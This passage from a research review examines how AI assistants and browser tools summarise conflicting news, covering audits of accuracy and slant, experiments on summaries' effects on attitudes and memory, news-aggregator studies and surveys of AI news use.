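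Xia and colleagues count a shift towards neutral wording as an improvement, but it is an error if a summary is meant to be faithful to its source. The software labeled 5,396 articles as slanted and 8,381 as neutral. For an average browser, about 1,650 of the slanted articles got a less slanted summary. The researchers report that 94.7 percent of the neutral articles kept a neutral summary, which leaves about 440 that gained a slant. (The 2.6 percent in the table above is about half of the remaining 5.3 percent, so it seems to average shifts to the left and to the right.) The average browser therefore made about 1,650 improvements and 440 mistakes by the researchers' standard, but about 2,090 mistakes by the standard of fidelity, or about 15 percent of its summaries.

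Both counts are approximate. GPT-5.2 matched a human reader's label for ideological bias on 80 percent of a small sample, so some of these changes are labeling errors. The instructions for that label also told GPT-5.2 to ignore views that a text merely quotes or describes. If outlet D calls the protest a riot, a summary that reads "There was disorder at a protest" would count as neutral, and so might one that reads "The article calls the protest a riot". Only the second keeps D's judgement, and it attributes that judgement to D, which suits disputes over blame. The audit's results don't show how many of its neutral summaries were of each kind.

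Xia and colleagues acknowledge that neutral wording makes the summaries reflect a journalist's original intent less well, since framing and tone can show readers how urgent an event is and where the journalist stands.

### State propaganda and maps of sources

NPR and NewsGuard used far fewer questions in their test of foreign propaganda. Huo explains that NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one asking whether the event had happened and one assuming it had, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

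An answer counted as a success only if it challenged the story at the start, analyzed it correctly and reached the right conclusion. Chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time. Among AI search summaries, Google's AI Overviews usually succeeded and Microsoft Bing's usually failed, with DuckDuckGo's in between. Google's appeared for all but three of the questions and Bing's for fewer than half, so comparing them involves small, unequal samples.

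The test was easier for the search engines than for the chatbots. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the false story, so one link to a fact-check was enough to pass, whether or not anyone would have clicked it. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines when NPR counted as failures only the answers that didn't challenge the story at all.

Some answers included the right warning but put it too late. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI credited the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't add until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR didn't count answers like this as successes. Google objected to the method, saying that many "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that questions like these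 are rare. The objection is fair as a description of ordinary use, but it is weaker when readers would have to get through several paragraphs of a false story to find the doubt.

The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) records which outlets and websites ten AI systems display when people ask about news and politics in Hungary. In the study, one assistant gave a web address for barely one source in eight, so its readers could seldom check who said what. The news site Index.hu was the tenth most-cited source, yet the assistants repeatedly told readers to treat it with care. Such a warning can help readers weigh conflicting accounts, but it is also editorializing if it comes from the assistant rather than a cited source.

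In the Romanian edition, the Media and Journalism Research Center found that different systems gave noticeably different sources for the same questions, much as Suzgun and colleagues found with the BBC questions. Two people who ask different assistants about the same dispute may therefore start from different sets of outlets. According to the center's *Mapping Information Pluralism on AI Systems*, the wider project aims to check whether answers "flatten contested issues". A list of visible sources can't settle that, because an assistant may cite both sides and still report only one.

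### Why the headline figures differ

Audits have reported that AI assistants have significant problems in 45 percent of their news answers, choose the right option 88 percent of the time, and write summaries that are 83 percent accurate. These headline figures can all be true because the audits counted different things.

| Audit | What it counted | What failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | Answers to open questions | Any significant issue, including missing links | 45% |
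| Suzgun and colleagues | Answers to multiple-choice questions | Any option other than the one from the BBC article | 12% |
| Xia and colleagues | Sentences in summaries of one article | Any detail that the article didn't support | 17% |
| Huo | Chatbots' answers about false stories | Anything short of a clear and correct rejection | About 25% |

An audit's scoring rule can affect the results more than the choice of chatbot. A chatbot could pick the right option in the BBC test without citing anything, but a factually correct answer could fail in the EBU study because it lacked a link. In Forum AI's audit, most of the failed election answers contained no factual error.

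Audits that score smaller units of text usually report lower failure rates. If a sentence makes three claims and one is unsupported, an audit that scores sentences records one failure out of one, while an audit that scores claims records one out of three. Huo mentions a paper from Washington University in St. Louis that counted claims and found no support in the cited sources for about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

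Neither Suzgun and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues tested a product on a set of articles they knew to conflict. The chatbots encountered disagreement by chance while searching for a single answer, and the browsers processed one page at a time. An auditor could run a better test with these products by sharing four reports of one protest with Chrome's assistant, asking for a summary, and checking whether it includes both injury counts and attributes each to the right source.

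The rate of contradictions per sentence gives a rough estimate of the rate per summary. The 90 summaries that Xia and colleagues examined closely had 880 sentences, or about 10 each. If each sentence has a 2.5 percent chance of contradicting the article, and errors are independent of each other, the chance that a ten-sentence summary has no contradictions is 0.975^10, or about 78 percent. About 22 percent of summaries would then contain at least one sentence that contradicts the article.

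This figure is only an illustration, because errors are probably not independent. A confusing article may cause three errors in one summary and none in the next. If every summary had ten sentences, the true share of summaries with an error could range from 2.5 percent, with the errors packed into as few summaries as possible, to 25 percent, with no summary containing more than one. The nine made-up claims in the close reading were each in a different summary, so they affected 1 percent of the sentences but 10 percent of the summaries.

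The published figures also allow a check of the method, which predicts that every sentence would have support in 29 percent of Edge's summaries, 16 percent of Comet's and 7 percent of Chrome's. The actual shares were 25, 42 and 12 percent. The prediction is close for Edge but far too low for Comet. Comet's errors may cluster in fewer summaries, or its summaries may be shorter than the assumed ten sentences. With five sentences each, the predicted share for Comet would be 40 percent.

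## Experiments on what AI summaries do to readers

An audit can show that a summary left out one side of a dispute, but not whether the omission changed what anyone believed. To measure that, researchers randomly assign people to different texts and compare their answers afterwards. Most recent experiments on AI summaries used health searches, product reviews, video clips or online discussions instead of conflicting news reports, but they are still useful because several tested summaries that left out or contradicted part of their source.

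### One-sided summaries of a balanced search page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a summary presents only one side of search results that disagree. In April 2025, they showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about one of four disputed health issues: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed, in random order, four results that emphasized benefits, four that emphasized harms and four that were neutral, such as a definition of raw milk. The web addresses were fictitious, so participants couldn't judge a result by its publisher.

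A control group of 396 people saw only these results. Four other groups of about 400 people each also saw an AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote the summaries, each about 100 words long, from the headlines and snippets on the page, with instructions to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms. This is one-sided selection, although the page still showed the other side's results.

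Participants then rated the issue on three six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise). They also rated their likely behavior, such as drinking raw milk, and their support for a related policy, such as restricting its sale. The table gives the average shift towards the summary's position, compared with the control group. The first number is in points on the six-point scale, and the number in parentheses is in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

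| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.38 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.27) |
| Intended behavior | 0.15 (0.09) | 0.35 (0.21) |
| Policy support | 0.06 (0.04) | 0.34 (0.23) |

The shifts are small. If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 60 percent of the people who read a summary of benefits, rather than 50 percent, would be more favorable than the average person in the control group. But two groups that read opposite summaries of the same results would differ by about 0.77 points, or half a standard deviation.

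Xu and colleagues conclude that the summaries affected all three outcomes, but their main test shows only whether the three groups (benefits, harms and no summary) differ at all. When they compared each kind of summary with the control group separately, the summaries of harms had a clear effect on all three outcomes, while the summaries of benefits had a clear effect only on attitudes. This doesn't prove that harms are more persuasive, because the differences in strength between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance.

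The placement of a summary mattered less than whether there was one. A summary of harms moved attitudes by 0.26 points more at the top of the page than in the middle, which implies shifts of about 0.53 points at the top and 0.27 in the middle. For summaries of benefits, the difference was 0.15 points and could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues found no effect of placement on intentions or policy support. Moving summaries down the page might therefore weaken their influence on attitudes, but probably wouldn't remove it.

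People who trusted AI more were more influenced by its summaries in four of the six comparisons in the table. For example, the effect of benefit summaries on attitudes was 0.25 points larger for each extra point of trust on a six-point scale. However, trust made no detectable difference to how much summaries of harms changed attitudes, so distrusting AI did not reliably protect people from being influenced. Participants reported their trust after seeing the page, so some may have reported more trust in AI because they had just found its summary convincing.

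The result is relevant to conflicting news because the summaries only repeated information already on the page. They could therefore only change what stood out, which is how Entman defines framing. Xu and colleagues didn't test a summary that gave both sides. Earlier experiments with competing frames suggest that such a summary would leave average attitudes near those of the control group if the two sides' arguments were equally strong.

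### Reading the sources after the summary

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had people read both an AI summary and some of the material it was supposed to summarize, whereas participants in the search experiment couldn't open the results. They asked 278 Americans to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants first saw each product's description, then read an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in either order. They rated the product at each stage.

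The researchers reversed the judgments in real Amazon summaries, changing praise for a camera's "fast" autofocus into a complaint that it was slow. Some participants therefore read a positive summary with negative reviews, or the reverse.

When the summary and the reviews conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews. The summary had more influence when participants read it first, but the reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. Reading the sources could therefore correct a first impression from the summary. For news, this suggests that someone who reads a one-sided account of the invented protest and then opens outlet D's report might change their mind. But the experiment showed everyone the reviews, while a person using a search engine has to choose to open an article.

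Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Surveys that ask people how much they rely on AI summaries may therefore underestimate the summaries' influence.

An experiment on product reviews found a much larger effect. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people said they would buy a product in 84 percent of cases after reading positive AI summaries, compared with 52 percent after reading the original reviews. Shoppers may be easier to persuade because they have no earlier opinion of a particular product, whereas many people already have a view on fluoride or the police. The size of this effect is therefore a poor guide to how much AI summaries of political news influence readers.

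### Changes to memory

A summary can also change what people remember of something they have already seen. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) first measured errors in AI summaries of video and then tested how one such error affects memory. They used two short, nearly identical animated clips of a red car hitting a pedestrian at an intersection, one with a stop sign and the other with a yield sign.

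The models were ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), each model wrote five summaries of each clip, and 19 of the 20 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6 percent of the central details, and 60 percent of the summaries added things that weren't in the video, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles. The test used only two clips and one prompt, so these figures are not a reliable error rate for video summaries, and they don't apply to summaries of text.

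For the memory test, 331 people watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and answered 12 two-choice questions. The researchers had edited AI summaries so that some people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign, and vice versa. The experiment tested the effect of a planted error, not of the models' own mistakes.

Among people whose summary had the right sign, 83.6 percent remembered which sign they had seen, compared with 44.8 percent of those whose summary had the wrong sign. The second figure is worse than guessing. Accuracy was 96.6 percent on whether the scene took place by day or at night, so they hadn't just forgotten the video. The gap of 39 percentage points probably overstates the damage from the wrong summary, because the correct one may have reminded some people of a sign they would otherwise have forgotten.

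The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that the label made no difference, and neither did people's trust in AI or familiarity with it. Some of the results on search summaries suggest that knowing an AI wrote a summary may help readers resist its opinions, but in this experiment it didn't help them notice a wrong detail.

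SmarterArticles describes experiments on this kind of error that Loftus, Miller and Burns published in 1978, in which 1,242 people saw slides of a car hitting a pedestrian. Some of them then received misleading information that swapped a stop sign for a yield sign, and they did worse on later memory tests. The misleading information had a larger effect when given just before the test than right after the slides. Sim and colleagues had people read the summary and take the test in the same session, so the summary's effect might be weaker after a delay.

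People who read about a protest usually weren't there, so the experiments with clips show how a summary could change memory, but not how much it changes memory of news. A closer parallel would be someone who reads an article in the morning that gives the hospital's count of 11 injured, then a summary in the evening that gives only the police figure of 3. If memory works the same way for articles as for clips, that person might later believe the article had also given 3.

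An experiment from 2025 used written articles, including one on Thai politics after the 2023 election. According to the blog post *Slip through the chat*, 180 people read three articles and then read AI summaries of them, discussed them with a chatbot, or did neither. Some of the summaries and conversations contained false details. People who had a misleading conversation were 2.92 times as likely to form false memories as those who read only the original articles. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* adds that people given misleading summaries or conversations remembered less of the true information and were less confident in what they did remember.

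This matters for AI assistants because users can ask follow-up questions. If an assistant merges two sources in its first answer and wrongly writes that police counted 11 injured, the user may ask why the police count was so high, which would repeat the error. However, the experiment used planted falsehoods, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

### Tone and balance in rewritten news

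Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, had GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 rewrite a real political news story as an article instead of summarizing it. The story was about local emergency managers who doubted that they could count on FEMA, the American federal disaster agency. The rewrites were either neutral or highly emotional in tone, and either balanced or one-sided. Forty-five people read each of the four versions, and another 45 read the original.

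The paper's abstract reports that emotional language increased negative emotions and made the article seem less trustworthy, while balance had subtler effects. Readers found the article more biased and surprising when it combined both sides with emotional language. The researchers connect this to the "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see balanced coverage as biased against their side. But the introduction describes the effects of tone as minimal and those of framing as larger, so the study is weak evidence about whether tone or framing matters more.

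The small groups make it hard to rule out modest effects. A comparison of the two balanced versions with the two one-sided ones has 90 people in each group. By a standard calculation, it would have just under a 40 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, about the size Xu and colleagues found for attitudes.

The versions may also have differed less in balance than the researchers intended. They had software classify each sentence as for, against or neutral, then measured the mix with Shannon entropy:

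H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of sentences in each class. The score is 0 if every sentence takes the same position and about 1.58 if the three classes are equal. The balanced versions scored 1.40 and 1.37, and the one-sided versions scored 1.30 and 1.22. A text with 60 percent of its sentences on one side, 20 percent on the other and 20 percent neutral would also score 1.37, so these scores don't confirm that the balanced versions gave both sides equal space, or that the one-sided versions left one out. Three human reviewers also checked the rewrites and gave this story the lowest average score of the three stories for clear framing.

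The neutral rewrites tended to contain fewer direct quotations, although the prompts didn't mention quotations. If a model removed a police chief's quotation about a "riot" to make a story more neutral, readers would lose both the word and its attribution to the chief.

Readers' suspicion of emotional but balanced articles raises a problem for summaries that keep both sides' judgments. A summary that attributes "excessive force" to outlet A and "riot" to outlet D would be more faithful than "clash", but some readers might find it more biased. In the experiment, though, the models made the article's own language more emotional. Readers may react differently to loaded words quoted with attribution, which the researchers didn't test.

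After rating the article, participants learned that an AI had modified it, and their ratings of its trustworthiness rose modestly. The study's flow chart shows that they also saw the original article at this point, so the disclosure may not have caused the increase. By contrast, *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, reported in its preliminary results that revealing concealed AI use later reduced an article's credibility. Telling readers at the start that AI had written or helped write the article had no significant effect.

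### How long effects last and whether AI matters

None of these results shows a lasting effect. Xu and colleagues' participants typically finished the study in under five minutes, and Sim and colleagues tested memory soon after people read the summary. A shift of 0.4 points could disappear by the next morning, or it could grow if someone who follows a dispute for weeks keeps reading summaries that favor the same side. Experiments in which each person sees one summary on a topic can't show which happens.

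The artificial setting could bias the results in either direction. Paid participants may read a summary more carefully than someone glancing at a phone, which would exaggerate its effect. But people doing their own searches may care more about the answer and trust a familiar search engine more than a mock page, which would make the experiments understate the effect. Xu and colleagues found no difference in reading time between pages with and without summaries, so the effect wasn't simply due to people spending longer on the page.

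Human-written summaries would probably have some of the same effects. The 1978 experiments found memory errors long before AI wrote summaries, and the label "AI" or "human" made no difference in the new memory study. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which AI-written political messages were at least as persuasive as human-written ones. But their own experiment had no human-written summary for comparison, so it can't separate the influence of AI from that of any short, one-sided text in a prominent box.

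Summaries can also affect what people write. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on simulated social media. AI summaries improved the quality of people's comments, but fewer people engaged with the discussions, and the comments became more similar in meaning to the summaries. If news summaries have the same effect, a reader who sees "police and protesters clashed" may describe the event that way to others, including people who never saw the summary.

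### Hiding a disagreement

None of these experiments measured how readers are affected when a summary hides a disagreement between news outlets. Xu and colleagues compared one-sided summaries with no summary, and Khatiwada and colleagues changed the balance of a single article. To isolate the effect of flattening or merging, researchers would have to compare a summary that hides a conflict with one that reports it.

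The closest evidence comes from Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), who showed 144 people simulated online discussions of political topics. Some saw an AI summary of the discussion's main arguments, while others saw the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The written summaries made polarized discussions seem balanced, and people changed their opinions less. The percentages made people conform more to the majority than reading the comments alone did.

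These results suggest that a summary can mislead readers about a dispute without changing their opinions. Someone who already blamed the police for the violence at the protest might read a summary that obscures the outlets' disagreement and still blame the police, but wrongly believe that the outlets agreed about what happened. Researchers who asked readers only who was to blame would find no effect.

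They also suggest a problem with giving readers a count of sources. "Two outlets report 11 injured and one reports 3" would show that the reports differ, but it might also push readers towards 11, even though both outlets relied on the same hospital. Naming the hospital might reduce this effect, but the experiment can't show whether it would, because commenters in a discussion usually give their own views.

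A direct test could use the four reports of the protest. Researchers would randomly assign people to read the full reports, a flattened summary, a one-sided summary or a summary that attributes each claim. Each summary would need an AI-written and a human-written version of similar length. Participants would then answer three kinds of question:

- whether the outlets agreed on the number of injured and on who started the violence
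- who gave each figure
- whom they themselves blamed, and how confident they were

Asking again a week later would show whether any difference lasted. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between two versions, the researchers would need about 250 people in each group, or about 1,750 across seven groups. Xu and colleagues recruited more people than that.

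## News aggregators and surveys of audiences

Before AI assistants, people who wanted several outlets' reports in one place often used a news aggregator, which collects and ranks reports but links to them instead of rewriting them. For years, researchers have studied the everyday use of aggregators and search engines, but they have mostly measured exposure, meaning which outlets people visit, and much less often what people believe afterwards.

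### The closure of Google News in Spain

Google shut its Spanish news aggregator on 16 December 2014, shortly before a new law let newspapers charge for the snippets it displayed. In *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021) used the closure to measure how an aggregator changes what people read. They had browsing records from users of Microsoft products in Spain who had agreed to share their data.

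People who choose an aggregator may like news more, so comparing them with everyone else would be misleading. The researchers instead paired each of 2,317 Google News users with a non-user who read about the same amount and kinds of news after the closure, when neither person had it. They then compared what each pair had read in the weeks before the closure. If both people had the same appetite for news, any difference in those weeks was due to Google News.

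Athey and colleagues report differences in logarithms, which the table converts to percentages.

| Pages viewed | Log difference | Google News users compared with their pairs, before the closure |
|---|---|---|
| All news, including the Google News page | 0.197 | 22% more |
| All publishers' pages | 0.096 | 10% more |
| Articles | 0.288 | 33% more |
| Publishers' home pages | −0.085 | 8% fewer |
| The 20 largest publishers | 0.022 | No clear difference |
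| Smaller publishers | 0.263 | 30% more |

Google News therefore sent people to articles and let them skip the publishers' home pages. The time people spent on articles rose as well, so they weren't just glancing at them. After the closure, people read less breaking news, less hard news (anything except sport and celebrities) and less about subjects that their favorite outlets covered thinly.

The most relevant result for conflicting coverage is how people divided their reading on a single topic among outlets. Athey and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each outlet's share of a person's reading. Someone who reads only one outlet scores 1, and someone who divides their reading equally between two scores 0.5. On Catalan independence, a subject on which Spanish newspapers disagree sharply, the average was 0.53 for pages that people reached through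 Google News and 0.80 for pages they reached by going straight to an outlet. Someone who read eight articles from one outlet and one from another would score about 0.80. The average for pages reached through search engines was 0.79, about the same as for direct visits.

People who read a second outlet may not get a different account, though. Athey and colleagues point out that small publishers may offer different viewpoints or may mostly copy larger ones, and they can't tell which from their data. They also studied only desktop users of Microsoft products. Calzada and Gil's *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (2020) examines the same closure and supports the overall result, finding that daily visits to Spanish news outlets fell by between 8 and 14 percent. Neither finding is about what readers came to believe. A person who read about Catalan independence in two newspapers may have understood the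 dispute better, or may have ignored the newspaper they disliked.

### Search engines and the range of outlets

Other researchers have asked whether search engines limit people to outlets they already agree with. In *Automated Serendipity*, Fletcher and Nielsen (2018) used survey data from the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany and Spain. People who found news through search engines used more online outlets on average, were more likely to use both left-leaning and right-leaning ones, and had a more even balance between the two. The survey can't rule out that people with broad tastes in news are more likely to search for it.

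In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) studied the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. Search engines and social media were associated with a greater ideological distance between individuals, but also with more exposure to outlets on the side each person liked less. Both can be true because a left-leaning reader who normally visits one moderate newspaper might reach several strongly left-wing articles through search, along with a right-wing one. But most reading came from people going directly to the home pages of their favorite outlets, which were usually mainstream, so neither effect could change the overall pattern much.

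### From ranking to belief

In *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested whether the order of search results changes what people think, using five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the largest American experiment, 2,100 people read short descriptions of the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, said how they would vote, used a mock search engine, and then answered again. Everyone could open the same pages, but one group saw those favoring one candidate first, another saw those favoring the opponent first, and a third saw a mixed order.

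The number of people who said they would vote for the candidate at the top of their results rose by 37.1 percent. This is a relative increase, so if half of the participants had favored that candidate beforehand, about 69 percent did afterwards. Americans were probably easier to sway because they had little reason to hold firm views on Australian politicians. The effect was smaller in India, where people were about to vote in a real election.

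In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) then tried to prevent the effect. Without a warning, the biased ranking shifted voting preferences by 39.0 percent. An alert about the bias reduced the shift to 22.1 percent, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 13.8 percent. Only alternating the candidates' pages in the results removed it completely. By analogy, arranging the material more fairly may help readers more than a label warning that "AI can make mistakes".

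Previews can affect confidence as well as opinion. For *A Little Bit of Knowledge*, Anspach, Jennings and Arceneaux (2019) assigned about 1,000 people to read a full article on the safety of genetically modified food, a mock Facebook feed with short article previews, or nothing. People who saw only the previews learned a little but tended to overestimate how much they knew, especially if they were people who seek out emotional experiences. Someone who sees only outlet D's preview of the invented protest, "3 hurt as rioters attack police", might similarly feel well informed without learning that the hospital had counted 11 injured.

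### Outlets side by side

AllSides and Ground News show several outlets' versions of a story together and label each outlet's political leaning. The labels aren't always available. Ground News' page for *Reuters Report Shows Slow Adoption of AI News Chatbots* had no bias information for the outlets covering the story. Readers could still compare the outlets' own words, but they had to pay to see the factuality ratings.

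Direct evidence that such services leave readers better informed is hard to find, but there are good experiments on the labels. In *How Do We Raise Media Bias Awareness Effectively?*, Spinde and colleagues (2022) gave 985 people a slanted article with different combinations of three aids. Highlighted passages and a warning about media bias both made readers more aware of the slant. A label giving the article's political position, the closest of the three to what AllSides and Ground News provide, had no effect. None of the aids changed readers' attitudes.

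Reliability labels have also had disappointing results. Aslett and colleagues (2022), in *News Credibility Labels Have Limited Average Effects*, surveyed 3,337 Americans in a field experiment that added NewsGuard's ratings to some participants' search results and social media feeds. After three weeks, they detected no change in how much low-quality news people read on average, or in whether people believed popular false claims about COVID-19. The heaviest readers of unreliable sites did show signs of improvement.

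These experiments suggest that readers can become more aware of slant without becoming better informed. But Spinde and colleagues showed each person only one article, so they didn't test comparison, the main attraction of a side-by-side page. Someone who sees that outlet A reports 11 injured and outlet D reports 3 learns something about the coverage even if they ignore both labels. Researchers could test this properly by asking users of these services which figures were in dispute and who had supplied them.

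### What carries over to AI summaries

An AI assistant also has to choose outlets and put their claims in some order, so selection and ranking probably affect its readers in the same direction, though the size of the effects may differ. The Australian search experiment measured the effect of a whole results page that people could explore for several minutes, whereas a summary of the protest might be two sentences long. Alternating between accounts is also harder in a summary because one has to come first, although a company could vary the order between users to prevent an overall bias.

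The findings about the number of outlets apply less well to AI summaries. People who visited more outlets through Google News saw more headlines in the outlets' own words, but an AI summary can cite four outlets and give readers a single account. Suppose an aggregator lists "Police charge protest, 11 hurt" from outlet A above "Rioters pelt police with bottles" from outlet D. A person who opens neither article can still see that the newsrooms disagree, but wouldn't learn this from an AI summary of the same articles that reads "Several people were injured in clashes at a protest".

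According to the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, NewsGuard is launching a chatbot that uses only sources it has rated as reliable and links to them prominently. This should keep out many known falsehoods. But all four outlets in the protest example could be rated as reliable, and the chatbot would still have to handle their disagreement.

### How many people use AI for news

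Estimates of how many people in the United Kingdom use AI for news in 2026 range from 4 to 21 percent, mostly because researchers ask different questions. The low figure comes from the *Digital News Report*, an annual survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at the University of Oxford. According to Press Gazette, a British trade publication, the survey found that 4 percent of people in the United Kingdom and 6 percent in the United States use chatbots for news weekly. The high figure comes from *News Report 2026* by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Ofcom asked about the past month instead of the past week and defined news broadly to include stories people came across by chance.

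The institute also runs a separate survey on AI. For its *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, it surveyed people in Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Simon (2026), who co-wrote the report with two others, describes the results in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. Pew's figure for the United States comes from its February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, published in *Americans and AI 2026*.

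| Survey | Place | What people reported | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Digital News Report* | United Kingdom | Using chatbots for news in the past week | 4 |
| *Digital News Report* | United States | Using chatbots for news in the past week | 6 |
| *Digital News Report* | All countries surveyed | Using chatbots for news in the past week | 10 |
| *Generative AI and News Report* | Six of the nine countries | Using AI for news | 9 |
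| Pew | United States | Using chatbots to get news | 13 |
| Ofcom | United Kingdom | Using AI tools for news in the past month | 21 |

Even within a single country, the reported share of people who get news from chatbots depends on how often they must do so to be counted. In Pew's earlier results, published in *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2 percent of adults said they got news from chatbots often, 7 percent sometimes and 16 percent rarely. A headline could therefore truthfully give the share as 2, 9 or 25 percent.

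The use of AI for news is growing in most of these surveys and is highest among younger adults. In the six countries that the Reuters Institute has followed since 2024, the share using AI for news rose from 3 percent to 6 and then 9 percent. In Ofcom's survey of 5,397 adults, 37 percent of those aged 25 to 34 used AI for news, according to *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026).

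Few people depend on AI for news, though. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the *Digital News Report*, reports that 1 percent call it their main source. Ofcom found that only 5 percent of British adults get their news solely through intermediaries, which include social media, search engines, aggregators and AI tools. Adults aged 25 to 34, who use AI most, also use the most news sources. Telecompaper's *One fifth of UK adults use AI tools to access news* gives Ofcom's averages as about 12 sources a month for all adults and 18 for this age group. Many users could therefore come across a conflicting report elsewhere, but they would have to notice that it was about the same event.

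Far more people see AI summaries than get news from a chatbot. Simon reports that 57 percent of people across the nine countries had seen or used AI-generated search answers in the past week, and 20 percent had seen a bullet-point AI summary on a news item. The search figure covers all subjects, not just news, and Google shows fewer AI Overviews for breaking news than for other searches.

In the institute's survey, 35 percent of those who use chatbots for news said one reason was to compile stories from different outlets, and 33 percent said they had asked a chatbot to assess the reliability of a news source. About one person in ten uses chatbots for news, so those who compile stories this way are only 3 or 4 percent of everyone surveyed. A summary that hides the differences between outlets' stories would fail at a task these people chose the chatbot for.

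### Trust and blame

Trust depends greatly on whom researchers ask. In the *Digital News Report*, 20 percent of the public trusted news from chatbots, including 44 percent of chatbot users and 17 percent of everyone else. In the nine-country survey, 72 percent of people who had used AI for news said they trusted the answers. People who distrust chatbots tend not to use them, so high trust among users is weak evidence that the answers are trustworthy.

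More people use AI for speed and ease than for reliability. Simon reports that 64 percent of people chose faster and easier answers as a reason, while 21 percent said they got more reliable information from AI than from other sources. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 24 percent of those who got news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true. About half at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate, so many people evidently keep using a source they know makes mistakes.

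When Ofcom asked people to rate online ways of getting news for trustworthiness, accuracy and impartiality, aggregators scored highest, AI services scored near the bottom, and social media and video sites came last. Ofcom notes that aggregators mainly direct people to traditional news providers, which may explain their higher scores.

In October 2025, the BBC published a survey by the polling company Ipsos alongside the EBU's audit. Just over a third of British adults said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35. When people saw errors in a summary, they blamed news providers as well as AI companies, even if the assistant had introduced the mistake. If an assistant wrote that "police counted 11 injured, according to outlet C", some readers could lose trust in outlet C even though it never reported that.

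Blame may work differently when a summary hides a disagreement, because readers are unlikely to notice. An outlet whose account was left out might not receive complaints, but it also wouldn't get the chance to persuade anyone.

### Clicking through to the sources

Opening the cited articles is the simplest way to find a disagreement that a summary left out. The *Digital News Report* found that, across 27 countries, 4 percent of people always or often clicked through to news sources from chatbots, compared with 19 percent from search engines and 17 percent from social media. These percentages include people who never use the service for news. Only 9 percent of people in those countries used chatbots for news, so roughly four in ten chatbot news users said they always or often clicked through.

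Retellings of the result can easily lose that distinction. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reported that 44 percent of active users trust AI-generated news but "only 4 percent regularly click through to original sources". The 44 percent is a share of users and the 4 percent is a share of everyone, but a reader would naturally take both as shares of users. Both numbers match the Reuters Institute's report, but the sentence makes users seem about ten times less likely to check sources than they said they were.

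Other surveys give somewhat lower shares. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* found that, among people who had seen AI answers in search results, about a third always or often clicked through and 28 percent rarely or never did.

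People who clicked through from chatbots were somewhat more likely than those who came from search or social media to want to verify the news or learn about its source. Fewer wanted more detail (51 percent, compared with 59 percent for search and 60 percent for social media). This is encouraging for conflicting coverage, but a reader who checks the figure of 3 injured by opening only a link to outlet D will find the same figure there.

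Browsing records suggest that people click less than they say they do. In *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), Pew analyzed searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary and on 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. Summaries may not explain the whole difference, because Google may show them more often for questions that need only a short answer. People who say they "often" click may also be thinking of searches that mattered to them, while Pew's records include trivial ones too.

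Publishers' traffic data support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. The Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI* reports that Google search traffic to publishers fell by a third worldwide in the year to November 2025. AI summaries are a plausible cause, but so are changes in ranking and news audiences moving to video. If summaries do replace visits, they differ from Google News's short snippets, which led people in Spain to read more articles.

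### What people can't report

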